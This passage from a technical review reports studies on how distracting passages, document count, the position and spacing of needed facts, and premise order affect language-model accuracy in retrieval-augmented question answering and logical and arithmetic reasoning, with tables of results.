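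Shared vocabulary alone didn't have this effect. An older attack called AddDoc, which had fooled earlier models with paragraphs worded like the question, left Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral at or slightly above their normal scores. The connection between the invented paragraphs also mattered. Llama-2-13B lost 15 points when they formed one complete trail and 7 when they came from separate trails. Mixtral and Llama-2-70B also did worse with the complete trail, though by a smaller margin, but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the separate ones.

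### How many distractors it takes

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept prompts at a fixed length and varied the share of lookalikes, which were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The rest of the prompt was either a few plain sentences about grass and sky, repeated over and over, or random Wikipedia passages. At 128,000 tokens, two of their four models had these accuracies:

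| Model and questions | Rest of the prompt | No lookalikes | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | Repeated text | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | Random passages | 91.5% | 87.0% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | Repeated text | 90.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | Random passages | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
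| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Repeated text | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Random passages | 82.5% | 76.5% | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Repeated text | 70.0% | 60.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Random passages | 49.0% | 51.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |

On Natural Questions, the first 10% of lookalikes caused at least half of the total loss. This is the "first drop of ink" in the title. The passages are 100 to 150 tokens long, so even 10% of such a prompt is about a hundred lookalikes, and 1% is about ten.

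On HotpotQA, by contrast, replacing all the random passages in the rest of the prompt with lookalikes made no clear difference, since each score is based on 200 questions and can easily be off by several points. The random passages had already lowered accuracy. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% when the rest of the prompt was repeated sentences and 69.0% when it was random passages. Perhaps a fact that shares few words with the question is hard to find in any ordinary prose, while almost anything stands out from the same few sentences repeated thousands of times.

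If a few lookalikes do most of the harm, removing only some of them should help very little. Gao and colleagues found this when they cut prompts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whether they removed mostly lookalikes or mostly random passages, so the gains seem to come from the shorter prompt. Removing lookalikes was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none remained.

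Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, found a compatible result with far shorter prompts. They surrounded a 50-word excerpt containing the answer with 19 distractors of the same length. Phi-2 had an F1 score of 70.4 with the excerpt alone, 45.9 when the distractors were the closest matches to the question, and 51.6 when the researchers swapped 15 of those for less related text. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 68.3, 38.7 and 45.5 in the same three conditions. The content of the distractors therefore matters at a fixed prompt length, but the swap recovered less than a quarter of the loss. The four close matches that stayed in the prompt may explain part of the remainder. The effect is also sensitive to excerpt length, as Qwen's gain from the swap shrank from 6.8 points to 2.0 with 80-word excerpts.

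*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) inserted a growing number of distractors between the two documents needed to answer two-hop questions. Scores fell, and they fell further when the distractors were on the same topic as the first needed document.

### Chroma's *Context Rot*

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) varied several of these features across 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells retrieval software, which searches documents and gives a model only the best matches. A finding that long prompts are unreliable therefore suits its business. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote the report. Troynikov and Huber co-founded Chroma, and Huber is its chief executive. The three published their code, and their results on distractors agree with other researchers' findings.

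In the main tests, a model had to find one sentence in a long text made up of either scientific papers or Paul Graham's essays. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week.

The researchers first changed how closely the answer sentence resembled the question. They wrote eight versions of that sentence for each question and scored the resemblance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In short prompts, the better models found even the least similar versions. As prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for those versions than for the more similar ones. Each question and answer stayed the same as the prompt grew, so the pair's difficulty can't explain the decline by itself.

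They then took an answer sentence that closely resembled its question and added distractors. One gave the advice of a college professor, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third the advice of a classmate in high school. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer prompts. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. This experiment used only one answer sentence and four distractors per subject, so the differences between distractors may not generalise.

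The third change was to the surrounding text, which the researchers either left intact or shuffled sentence by sentence. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although the researchers had expected the answer to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. They give no firm explanation for the result, but it suggests that a long, coherent document may be harder to search than the jumbled text in some artificial tests.

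Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past conversations. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens, and a gap remained when models reasoned before answering. This comparison is closer to everyday use but less controlled, because the full history adds length, unrelated text and text that resembles the relevant excerpts together.

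### Why retrieving more documents can lower accuracy

Someone who builds a retrieval system has to decide how many documents to pass to the model. With more documents, the needed one is more likely to be among them, but the model also has more distractors to deal with. Let $r(k)$ be the chance that the needed document is among the first $k$, $a(k)$ the model's accuracy when it is there, and $g$ its accuracy when it isn't. Overall accuracy is then

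$$A(k) = r(k)\,a(k) + \bigl(1 - r(k)\bigr)\,g$$

The numbers in the next table are invented, with $g$ set at 10%. The last column is for questions that need two documents. It assumes that retrieval finds each one independently with probability $r(k)$, so the chance of finding both is $r(k)^2$.

| Documents retrieved | Chance of finding a needed document | Accuracy with everything needed | Overall, one document needed | Overall, two needed |
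|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 86% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% | **69.5%** | 60.6% |
| 20 | 90% | 74% | 67.6% | **61.8%** |
| 40 | 93% | 66% | 62.1% | 58.4% |

When a question needs one document, accuracy peaks with ten documents in the prompt. Going from five documents to ten lowers the model's accuracy by six points when the needed document is included, and so does going from ten to twenty, but the first increase raises the chance of finding that document by ten points and the second by only five. When the question needs two documents, accuracy peaks at twenty, because a small gain in the chance of finding each one counts twice. Real two-hop questions may need even more, since the second document often has little in common with the question. For example, a search for *The Red Tree* could easily miss the page about the film.

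Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, measured how accuracy on Natural Questions changed with the number of retrieved passages for four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared BM25, a keyword search, with e5, which matches texts by their embeddings. The top 40 results included a relevant passage for 73% of questions with BM25 and 90% with e5. As passages were added, accuracy with e5 rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply, while accuracy with BM25 generally kept rising or fell slightly. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was lower than the share of questions for which retrieval had found a relevant passage, at every number of passages.

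The better search produced the worse decline. To test this, Jin and colleagues combined one passage that held the answer with a growing number that didn't. Passages without the answer did more harm when they came from e5 than from BM25, and Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones. Amiraz and colleagues found the same pattern within a single list of results, where useless passages distracted the model more the higher they ranked. A second ranking step, meant to improve the list, made the useless passages near the top even more distracting. A passage without the answer must closely resemble one with it to rank highly, so the useless passages that a stronger search still returns are harder to spot.

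A stronger model can handle more documents before the losses outweigh the gains. In Gao and colleagues' test, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 88% of Natural Questions correctly at 4,000 tokens when every other passage was a lookalike, and about 77% at 128,000. Accuracy fell about 11 points as the prompt grew from roughly thirty passages to a thousand. The larger prompt could still produce more correct answers if the thousand retrieved passages included the needed one much more often than the thirty did.

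### More documents at the same length

Retrieving more documents also makes the prompt longer, so these curves can't separate the effect of document count from that of length. Levy, Mazor and colleagues varied the number of documents while holding the length constant. They started with the 20 paragraphs that accompany each MuSiQue question and removed distractors until 15, 10, 8 or only the needed two to four remained. To make up the length, they extended each remaining paragraph with surrounding text from its Wikipedia article, and they kept the needed information in roughly the same position.

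When prompts had the same number of tokens, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 generally did better with a few long documents than with 20 short ones, by 5% to 10% on average. Their smaller versions showed the same pattern more weakly, and Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents.

However, the cause may be what the documents contain rather than how many there are. MuSiQue's distractors come from different articles on related subjects, and each can add another person, place or date that fits the question. Extending the needed paragraphs also adds text, but mostly about subjects the model already has to read about. When the researchers used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models' scores rose as the number of documents increased. If a large number of documents were harmful in itself, those scores should have fallen.

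## Where the needed facts stand and how far apart they are

Adding passages to a prompt usually moves the needed ones too. *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (released in 2023, published in 2024), measured how much moving them affects accuracy when nothing else in the prompt changes. Most later work on position builds on it.

"Lost in the Middle" tested six models on 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. This passage was placed at different positions among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages without the answer that a search had ranked as the closest matches. The question came last. Passages were at most 100 tokens long, so even the longest prompts were only a few thousand tokens. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, each in a standard and a long-window version, and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct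 and LongChat-13B.

Accuracy was generally highest when the passage with the answer was at the start or end of the list and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between its best and worst positions. It scored 88.3% when it was given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when it was given no passages and had to rely on its training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

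A longer context window did not help. The two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical curves whenever a prompt fitted into both. The dip also remained when Liu and colleagues replaced the distractors with random passages, and when they shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The shuffling matters because the distractors were otherwise sorted by relevance, and a model might reasonably treat the first search results as the best.

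In a simpler task, the models had to look up a random code in a list of up to 300 pairs. Both versions of Claude-1.3 were almost perfect, but some other models again did worst when the pair they needed was in the middle of the list. Putting the request before the list as well as after it raised the accuracy of the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% in its worst position to 100%. The same change made little difference on the questions about documents.

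The curve differed between models. Llama-2-7B was more accurate only when the needed facts were near the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B versions were more accurate when the facts were near either end. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, scored higher than the others, but its accuracy still dipped when the facts were in the middle. Flan-UL2, whose encoder lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, varied by only 1.9 points in prompts no longer than those in its training. Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the U shape comes from the structure of the untrained model, while Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in another paper called *Lost in the Middle* that it comes from the kinds of recall that training demands.

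### How much of the dip remains

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They put the passage with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last of 20 places, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst places, with thinking mode off.

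| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the models still did better at the ends than in the middle, but the effect was far smaller than for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may be chance. Random variation makes the difference between the best and worst of five scores positive even for a model unaffected by position, and 2.1 points is only about ten questions in 500. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek's curves were even flatter.

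Some of the improvement may come from easier distractors rather than better models, because Li and colleagues used random passages. Random passages had also raised the accuracy of the 2023 models, although they did not remove the dip. A list of 20 close matches would be a harder test for GPT-5.2.

Some newer models score perfectly on questions that need only one fact, so their accuracy shows no dip. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a Gemini 3 model gave the right answer and the right evidence every time, in prompts of up to a million characters. GPT-4.1 fell to 81% at that length, and models generally lost more on two-hop questions.

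Smaller models can also favour one end of the prompt. On MuSiQue questions in the 18-document test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.7% with both needed documents in the first third of the prompt, 28.2% with both in the middle third and 27.6% with both in the last. Ministral-8B's score fell by almost 15 points when both documents moved from the first third to the last.

Even a strong preference for certain positions may have little effect in a working retrieval system. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), earlier work found that position made only a marginal difference in practical settings, where it affects distracting passages as well as useful ones. For example, a model is more likely to miss both useful and misleading passages when they are in the middle.

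### What happens as the window fills

Tests with short prompts tended to find the dip, while some with prompts of around 100,000 tokens did not. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the share of the context window a prompt fills explains the difference. The researchers tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using prompts that filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They kept the needed facts together in one block at the start, middle or end of the prompt, as Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg had done in some of theirs.

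The dip in accuracy for facts in the middle was clearest in prompts that filled up to half the window. In longer prompts, accuracy for facts at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for facts at the end stayed higher. In a full window, Llama-3-70B did best with the facts at the end, worse with them in the middle and worst with them at the start. Half a window is about 4,000 tokens for this model and 64,000 for Llama-3.3-70B, yet the pattern changed at a similar share of the window in both. If the same is true of a model with a million-token window, facts at the start would keep their advantage over those in the middle until the prompt reached about half a million tokens, but this is an extrapolation from models of 2024 and early 2025.

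When the question comes last, these results can't distinguish a preference for the end of the prompt from a preference for facts near the question. If there are $n$ documents and the needed one has $a$ documents before it and $b$ after it, then

$$a + b = n - 1$$

so each step away from the start is also a step toward the question. Lengthening the prompt changes $n$ but still doesn't allow $a$ or $b$ to change alone. Moving the question would, but that also changes which tokens can draw on it.

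Position seems to affect whether a model finds a fact more than how it uses the fact. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a lookup question about the same text. For example, "Is Samantha younger than Julian?" requires combining two statements, while "Is Julie younger than Julian?" repeats one of them. Llama-3.3-70B got 74% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the paired lookup question correctly, and 35% when it hadn't. When the lookup answer was correct, position had much less effect on reasoning accuracy, and almost none for Mistral-Small-24B.

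Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by telling models the numbers of the two documents that held the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when those documents were in the last third, and narrowed the accuracy gap between the thirds. The hint also reduced the search from 18 documents to two, which could have made the reasoning easier too, so the models lost at most this much accuracy by overlooking documents.

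### Moving two needed documents apart

With two needed documents there is a third quantity, the number of documents $g$ between them:

$$a + g + b = n - 2$$

In a prompt of fixed length, widening the gap between two needed documents moves the first closer to the start, the second closer to the end, or both. One way to separate the effect of the gap from that of position is to compare the separated pair with two adjacent pairs, one placed where the first document was and the other where the second was. If only position matters, and the effects of the two positions add together, accuracy on the separated pair should be about halfway between accuracy on the two adjacent pairs.

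The 2024 experiments by Baker and colleagues allow this comparison, although their own analysis mostly compares averages over adjacent and separated placements. They put the documents needed for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue questions among distractors to make 20 in all. For two-hop questions, they used five adjacent placements, from 1 and 2 to 19 and 20, and four separated ones: 1 and 5, 5 and 10, 10 and 15, and 15 and 20. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, counting a reply as correct if it contained the answer:

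| Model and two-hop questions | 1 and 2 | 10 and 11 | 15 and 16 | 19 and 20 | 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 76.7% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5, MuSiQue | 56.2% | 41.2% | 43.9% | 52.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5, 2WikiMultihopQA | 65.8% | 58.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 56.4% |
| MPT-7B, HotpotQA | 51.9% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 53.2% | 41.5% |
| MPT-7B, MuSiQue | 30.4% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 36.4% | 22.2% |
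| MPT-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 26.9% |

Scores follow a U shape in every row. Moving an adjacent pair from whichever end of the prompt scored higher to places 10 and 11 lowered the score by 5 to 16 points. Separating the pair lowered it less: in five of the six rows, the pair at 10 and 15 scored 0.2 to 5.0 points below both adjacent pairs, and in the sixth it scored between them. The researchers' averages are less informative here because two of the five adjacent placements have both documents at an edge of the prompt, while no separated placement has more than one there.

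Zhang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this finding, but both studies found a large effect of position and a small effect of spacing over short distances. In Zhang's test on MuSiQue, accuracy varied by an average of 8.3 points depending on which third of the prompt held the facts, and by 1.9 points depending on the gap between facts within a third.

Zhang and colleagues also split the pair between two thirds, and argue that accuracy then collapses to the level of the weaker third. They call this the "weakest link effect". Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both documents in the first third, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each. Suppose instead that the model finds each document independently, with a probability that depends only on its third, and is equally good at joining the two once it has found them. The expected score for the split pair is then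 the geometric mean of the other two:

$$\sqrt{0.297 \times 0.187} \approx 0.236$$

The actual score is about two points below the geometric mean and almost three above the weaker third, so "collapse" is too strong. The documents in a split pair were also six or twelve places apart, so distance could explain the two-point shortfall. For Qwen2.5-14B, the score was 1.6 points below the geometric mean when the documents were in the first and middle thirds and 2.3 below when they were in the first and last, but only 0.2 below when they were in the middle and last.

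### Shorter documents and written reasoning

If models lose facts among distractors, shortening every document might help. Baker and colleagues tried this in two ways. One was to have a model summarise each document in at most 50 tokens. The other was to reduce each document to triples, which are facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Shaun Tan, wrote, The Red Tree". On MuSiQue, the average document shrank from 85 words to 32 as a summary and 35 as triples. They also tested chain of thought, with worked examples in the prompt. These are GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on MuSiQue's two-hop questions:

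| Form of the prompt | 1 and 2 | 10 and 11 | 19 and 20 | 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 56.2% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 38.2% |
| Full documents, chain of thought | 58.5% | 44.3% | 53.8% | 44.3% |
| Summaries | 39.5% | 34.5% | 41.1% | 32.0% |
| Triples | 34.7% | 28.3% | 33.9% | 27.0% |

Replacing full documents with summaries or triples made accuracy depend less on where the facts stood, but mostly by lowering accuracy for facts at the start and end of the prompt. Even with the facts in the worst positions, full documents gave higher accuracy than triples did with the facts in the best positions. A summary can leave out a fact that the question needs. BART wrote the summaries and Llama-2-7B produced the triples, so a current model would probably leave out fewer needed facts.

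Chain of thought raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in all four placements, most of all for the separated pair, but accuracy was still much higher when the documents were at the start. It also did not generally eliminate the accuracy lost by separating the documents. On HotpotQA, the pair at positions 10 and 15 scored 1.2 points below the lower-scoring adjacent pair without chain of thought and 3.3 points below it with chain of thought. With chain of thought and triples combined, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 8% to 14% on MuSiQue.

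The third model, a version of Llama-2-7B without instruction training, did too badly with full documents for its results to show much about the effect of position. On HotpotQA it scored at most 3.1% with full documents, compared with 12.2% with no documents.

### Spreading ten facts through a long prompt

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested much wider gaps. In their clearest task, a model was given a 32,000-token prompt containing a long table and had to list all ten rows that matched a condition, such as every person from China. In one experiment, the researchers kept the ten rows together and moved them through 16 positions. In the other, they spread the rows apart in 16 steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced across the whole table. Each model's score is the percentage of matching rows it listed.

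| Model | Rows together, worst position | Rows adjacent | First gap (about 240 tokens) | Spread across the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.0% | 100% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 91.5% | 100% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0% | 100% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 100% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 95.0% | 39.0% | 42.5% |

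All but the smallest of these models could find the block of rows almost anywhere. The researchers conclude that larger models have become robust to absolute position but not to spacing. But the position test used only the easiest spacing, so it doesn't show that position is harmless when facts are scattered.

Distance itself is also unlikely to cause most of the loss. If every extra token between the rows did some harm, accuracy should fall steadily as the gaps grow. For most of the models, it instead fell sharply at the first gap and changed much less over the next fourteen steps, while the gaps grew fifteenfold. Tian and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but a plausible explanation is that a model can keep copying once it finds one row in a solid block, whereas it has to find each scattered row separately. The task also doesn't require joining facts, since each row is an answer in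 itself.

Randomizing where the first row falls only partly keeps position from affecting the spacing test, because ten adjacent rows can start almost anywhere, while ten rows spread across the whole table must start at the top. A second task, completing code from scattered documentation, showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o-mini scored best at the ninth of the 16 spacings and worst at the seventh. The researchers built each task from only 15 to 20 original examples, so differences like this may be noise.

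Qin and colleagues studied the spacing of evidence in documents that had not been rearranged. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models, using 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and estimated the effect of dispersion while holding length, the amount of evidence, reasoning depth, task and model constant. The expected score was 1.1 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8) when the evidence was fairly scattered (the 75th percentile of dispersion within a task) than when it was fairly clustered (the 25th).

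Length also mattered more when the evidence was scattered. The same increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length was associated with a loss of 2.0 points for scattered evidence and 1.1 for clustered evidence. The paper's abstract calls the decline for scattered evidence sharp, which seems too strong for a two-point loss. However, these figures are averages over many tasks, and the effect could be larger in some of them.

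The comparison is observational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Questions with scattered evidence may be harder for reasons other than the four measured properties, and the statistical model does not include the evidence's position. Widely scattered evidence also extends close to both ends of the text, so the advantage of being near the ends could offset some of the harm from scattering. Separating the two effects would require moving the same evidence within the same documents, which is easy with a list of passages but would make many reports and novels incoherent.

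## The order of premises in proofs and word problems

The order of the rules in a logic problem doesn't affect which conclusions follow from them. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of what happens when only that order changes.

Each problem uses made-up words in its facts, such as "Alice is kone", and its if-then rules, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asks whether another statement about Alice is true. Rules have one to three conditions, and every step of a proof infers a rule's conclusion from its conditions. The prompt asks the models to say at each step whether they are using a fact or a rule, so they all reasoned in writing.

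The correct answer to every proof problem is yes, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes if only the answers were graded. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a reply as correct only if the whole proof was valid. They marked a reply wrong if it used even one invented fact or rule.

The test set has 200 problems for each number of needed rules from 4 to 12. Each problem appears in five premise orders and with 0, 5 and 10 distracting rules, which makes 200 × 9 × 5 × 3 = 27,000 prompts.

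### Measuring how far rules are out of order

Chen and colleagues measured how far the rules depart from forward order, here the order of the proof, with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules. If $C$ pairs are in the same relative order as in the proof, $D$ pairs are reversed, and there are $n$ rules, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a proof uses rules 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and the prompt lists them as 2, 1, 4, 3. Of the six pairs of rules, four keep their order and two are reversed (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 = 0.33$. Tau is 1 for forward order and −1 for exactly reversed order. The share of reversed pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, which is a quarter when tau is 0.5 and half when it is 0.

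Tau depends on how many pairs of rules are reversed, not on which ones. The orders 2, 3, 4, 1 and 2, 4, 1, 3 both have a tau of 0, although the first keeps steps 2, 3 and 4 together and the second has no consecutive steps next to each other. Tau also counts pairs of rules that don't depend on each other, whose order may matter little.

### Twelve rules in five orders

These are the shares of valid proofs for problems with 12 needed rules and no distractors:

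| Model | Forward (1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best with the forward order, but they differed on the others. PaLM 2-L's score fell steadily as tau fell. GPT-4-turbo did worst at a tau of 0.5, even though that order was the closest to forward.

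The order of the premises mattered more in longer proofs. With four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in every order. With eight, it scored 99.0% in forward order and averaged 93.5% over the three partly shuffled orders. Weaker models lost accuracy sooner. With seven rules, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 65.5% in forward order and averaged 22.5% in partly shuffled orders.

Some of this loss is expected, because forward order lists the rules in the order the proof uses them. Without distractors, a model can then write a valid proof by applying each rule in turn. In any other order, it has to search for the next rule that applies. This makes the problem harder for any reader, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model uses premises unreasonably.

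The position of the needed rules in the prompt doesn't explain the results. Chen and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L problems with eight needed rules and ten distractors, and grouped the needed rules at the start, middle or end. At each position, the model scored 67% to 68% in forward order and 39% to 40% in reversed order. Mixing the distractors in among the needed rules, as in the main experiments, made no clear difference either, with scores of 68.5% and 39.5% on the same kind of problem. However, the longest of these prompts had only about 300 tokens.

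### Invented facts and reversed proofs

Many of the errors came from models using the rules in the order listed. Suppose Alice is whiss, and the prompt lists "If hev, then juck" before "If whiss, then hev". A model can't apply the first rule until it has used the second to derive that Alice is hev. Chen and colleagues found that models often stated such a missing fact as if the problem had given it. In this example the fact is true, but the proof is still invalid because the model hasn't derived the fact yet.

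Invented facts caused errors in 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs when the rules were in forward order and 30.0% when they were reversed. For GPT-4-turbo, the share rose from 1.5% in forward order to between 10.0% and 12.5% in the other four orders. GPT-3.5-turbo more often replied wrongly that the conclusion couldn't be proved, in 24.5% of cases in forward order and 50% to 55% when the rules were partly shuffled.

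Giving up less often also explains why GPT-4-turbo did better on average with fully reversed rules than with partly shuffled ones (84.0% against 80.8%). It wrongly rejected the conclusion in 10.5% of cases when tau was 0.5, 4.5% when it was 0, 1.0% when it was −0.5, and never when the rules were fully reversed. Chen and colleagues connect this to backward chaining, in which a reasoner starts from the conclusion, finds a rule that would establish it, and then looks for rules that establish that rule's conditions. When the rules are reversed, this search uses them in the order they are listed. The explanation is plausible for GPT-4-turbo, but PaLM 2-L did worst with reversed rules.

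When the premises were in reversed order, GPT-4-turbo never rejected the conclusion. It failed 16% of the problems under the strict scoring, always because its proof used an invented fact or rule. If the researchers had scored only the final yes or no, its accuracy would probably have been close to 100%. These failures therefore matter mainly to someone who needs a sound argument as well as the right answer.

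### Adding rules that the proof doesn't need

Chen and colleagues ran the tests with distracting rules on the two stronger models. The table gives the models' scores on problems that need 12 rules, with the scores for the three partly shuffled orders averaged.

| Model | Distracting rules | Forward | Partly shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 96.5% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 80.5% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
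| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 88.0% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 5 | 64.0% | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 36.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

Adding five distractors widened the gap between forward and partly shuffled rules from 16 to 23 points for GPT-4-turbo and from 22 to 26 for PaLM 2-L. With ten, the gap narrowed to about 18 points for both, but the models were also failing many problems in forward order, so they had less accuracy to lose. As a share of the forward score, the loss kept growing. Shuffling reduced GPT-4-turbo's correct proofs by 16% without distractors and 30% with ten, and PaLM 2-L's by 24% and 50%.

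With ten distractors mixed in, a model can't just apply every rule on the list, yet the order of the needed rules still made a large difference. This also weakens the objection that forward order is only a hint, although it still gives some hint because the next needed rule is always further down.

### Word problems with rearranged sentences

To test the effect of order outside formal logic, Chen and colleagues made R-GSM, a set of 220 pairs of word problems. Each pair consists of a GSM8K problem with at least five sentences and a version with the sentences before the last one reordered. They made small edits for grammar and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same.

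| Model | Original order | Rearranged | Rearranged, if the model solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 64.9% |

In one rearranged problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. His loss of ten bills on the way home appears only after these steps. Because the loss happened before the spending, he has 40 bills when he gets home and ends up with 240 $5 bills. All four models got this wrong, although they had solved the original. One model followed the order of the sentences, subtracted the ten lost bills at the end and answered 290.

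On rearranged problems that GPT-4-turbo had solved in their original order, 45% of its errors came from overlooking the order of events. Another 15% came from sentences that depended on a quantity the problem hadn't given yet. Reordering reduced accuracy more on problems with longer solutions. On the 49 problems that need at least six steps, it lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 89.8% to 73.5%.

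These drops don't show how much a typical rearrangement would hurt. To help with the rewriting, the researchers ran a program that tried one order after another until a model failed, and they could use the failing order if it kept the answer the same. This can make order look harmful even if it isn't. If a model had an independent 10% chance of failing each version of a problem, the chance of finding at least one failure among ten versions would be

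$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

R-GSM therefore shows that some orders reduce accuracy, even in problems of five to eight sentences, but it doesn't show how common those orders are. Some rearrangements helped. The percentages imply that, after reordering, Gemini 1.0 Pro failed about 45 problems it had originally solved and solved about 20 it had originally failed.

### When the better order depends on the model

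There may be no consistently best order when a proof has only two premises, though forward order is a natural choice when it has many steps. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on default reasoning, which draws conclusions from general statements that allow exceptions. For example, "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" make it reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, unless we learn that Tweety is a penguin. For three such inference patterns, they also asked the questions with the two premises swapped.

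On the Tweety pattern, models typically did better with the specific premise ("Tweety is a bird") first, but when the prompt included worked examples, they often did better with the general premise first. In a second pattern, the inference is that Mary isn't an adult, because "Adults have driving licenses" and she has no license. On this pattern, the GPT-4o models did better with the specific premise first, while the GPT-4 Turbo models did worse, and one of them fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

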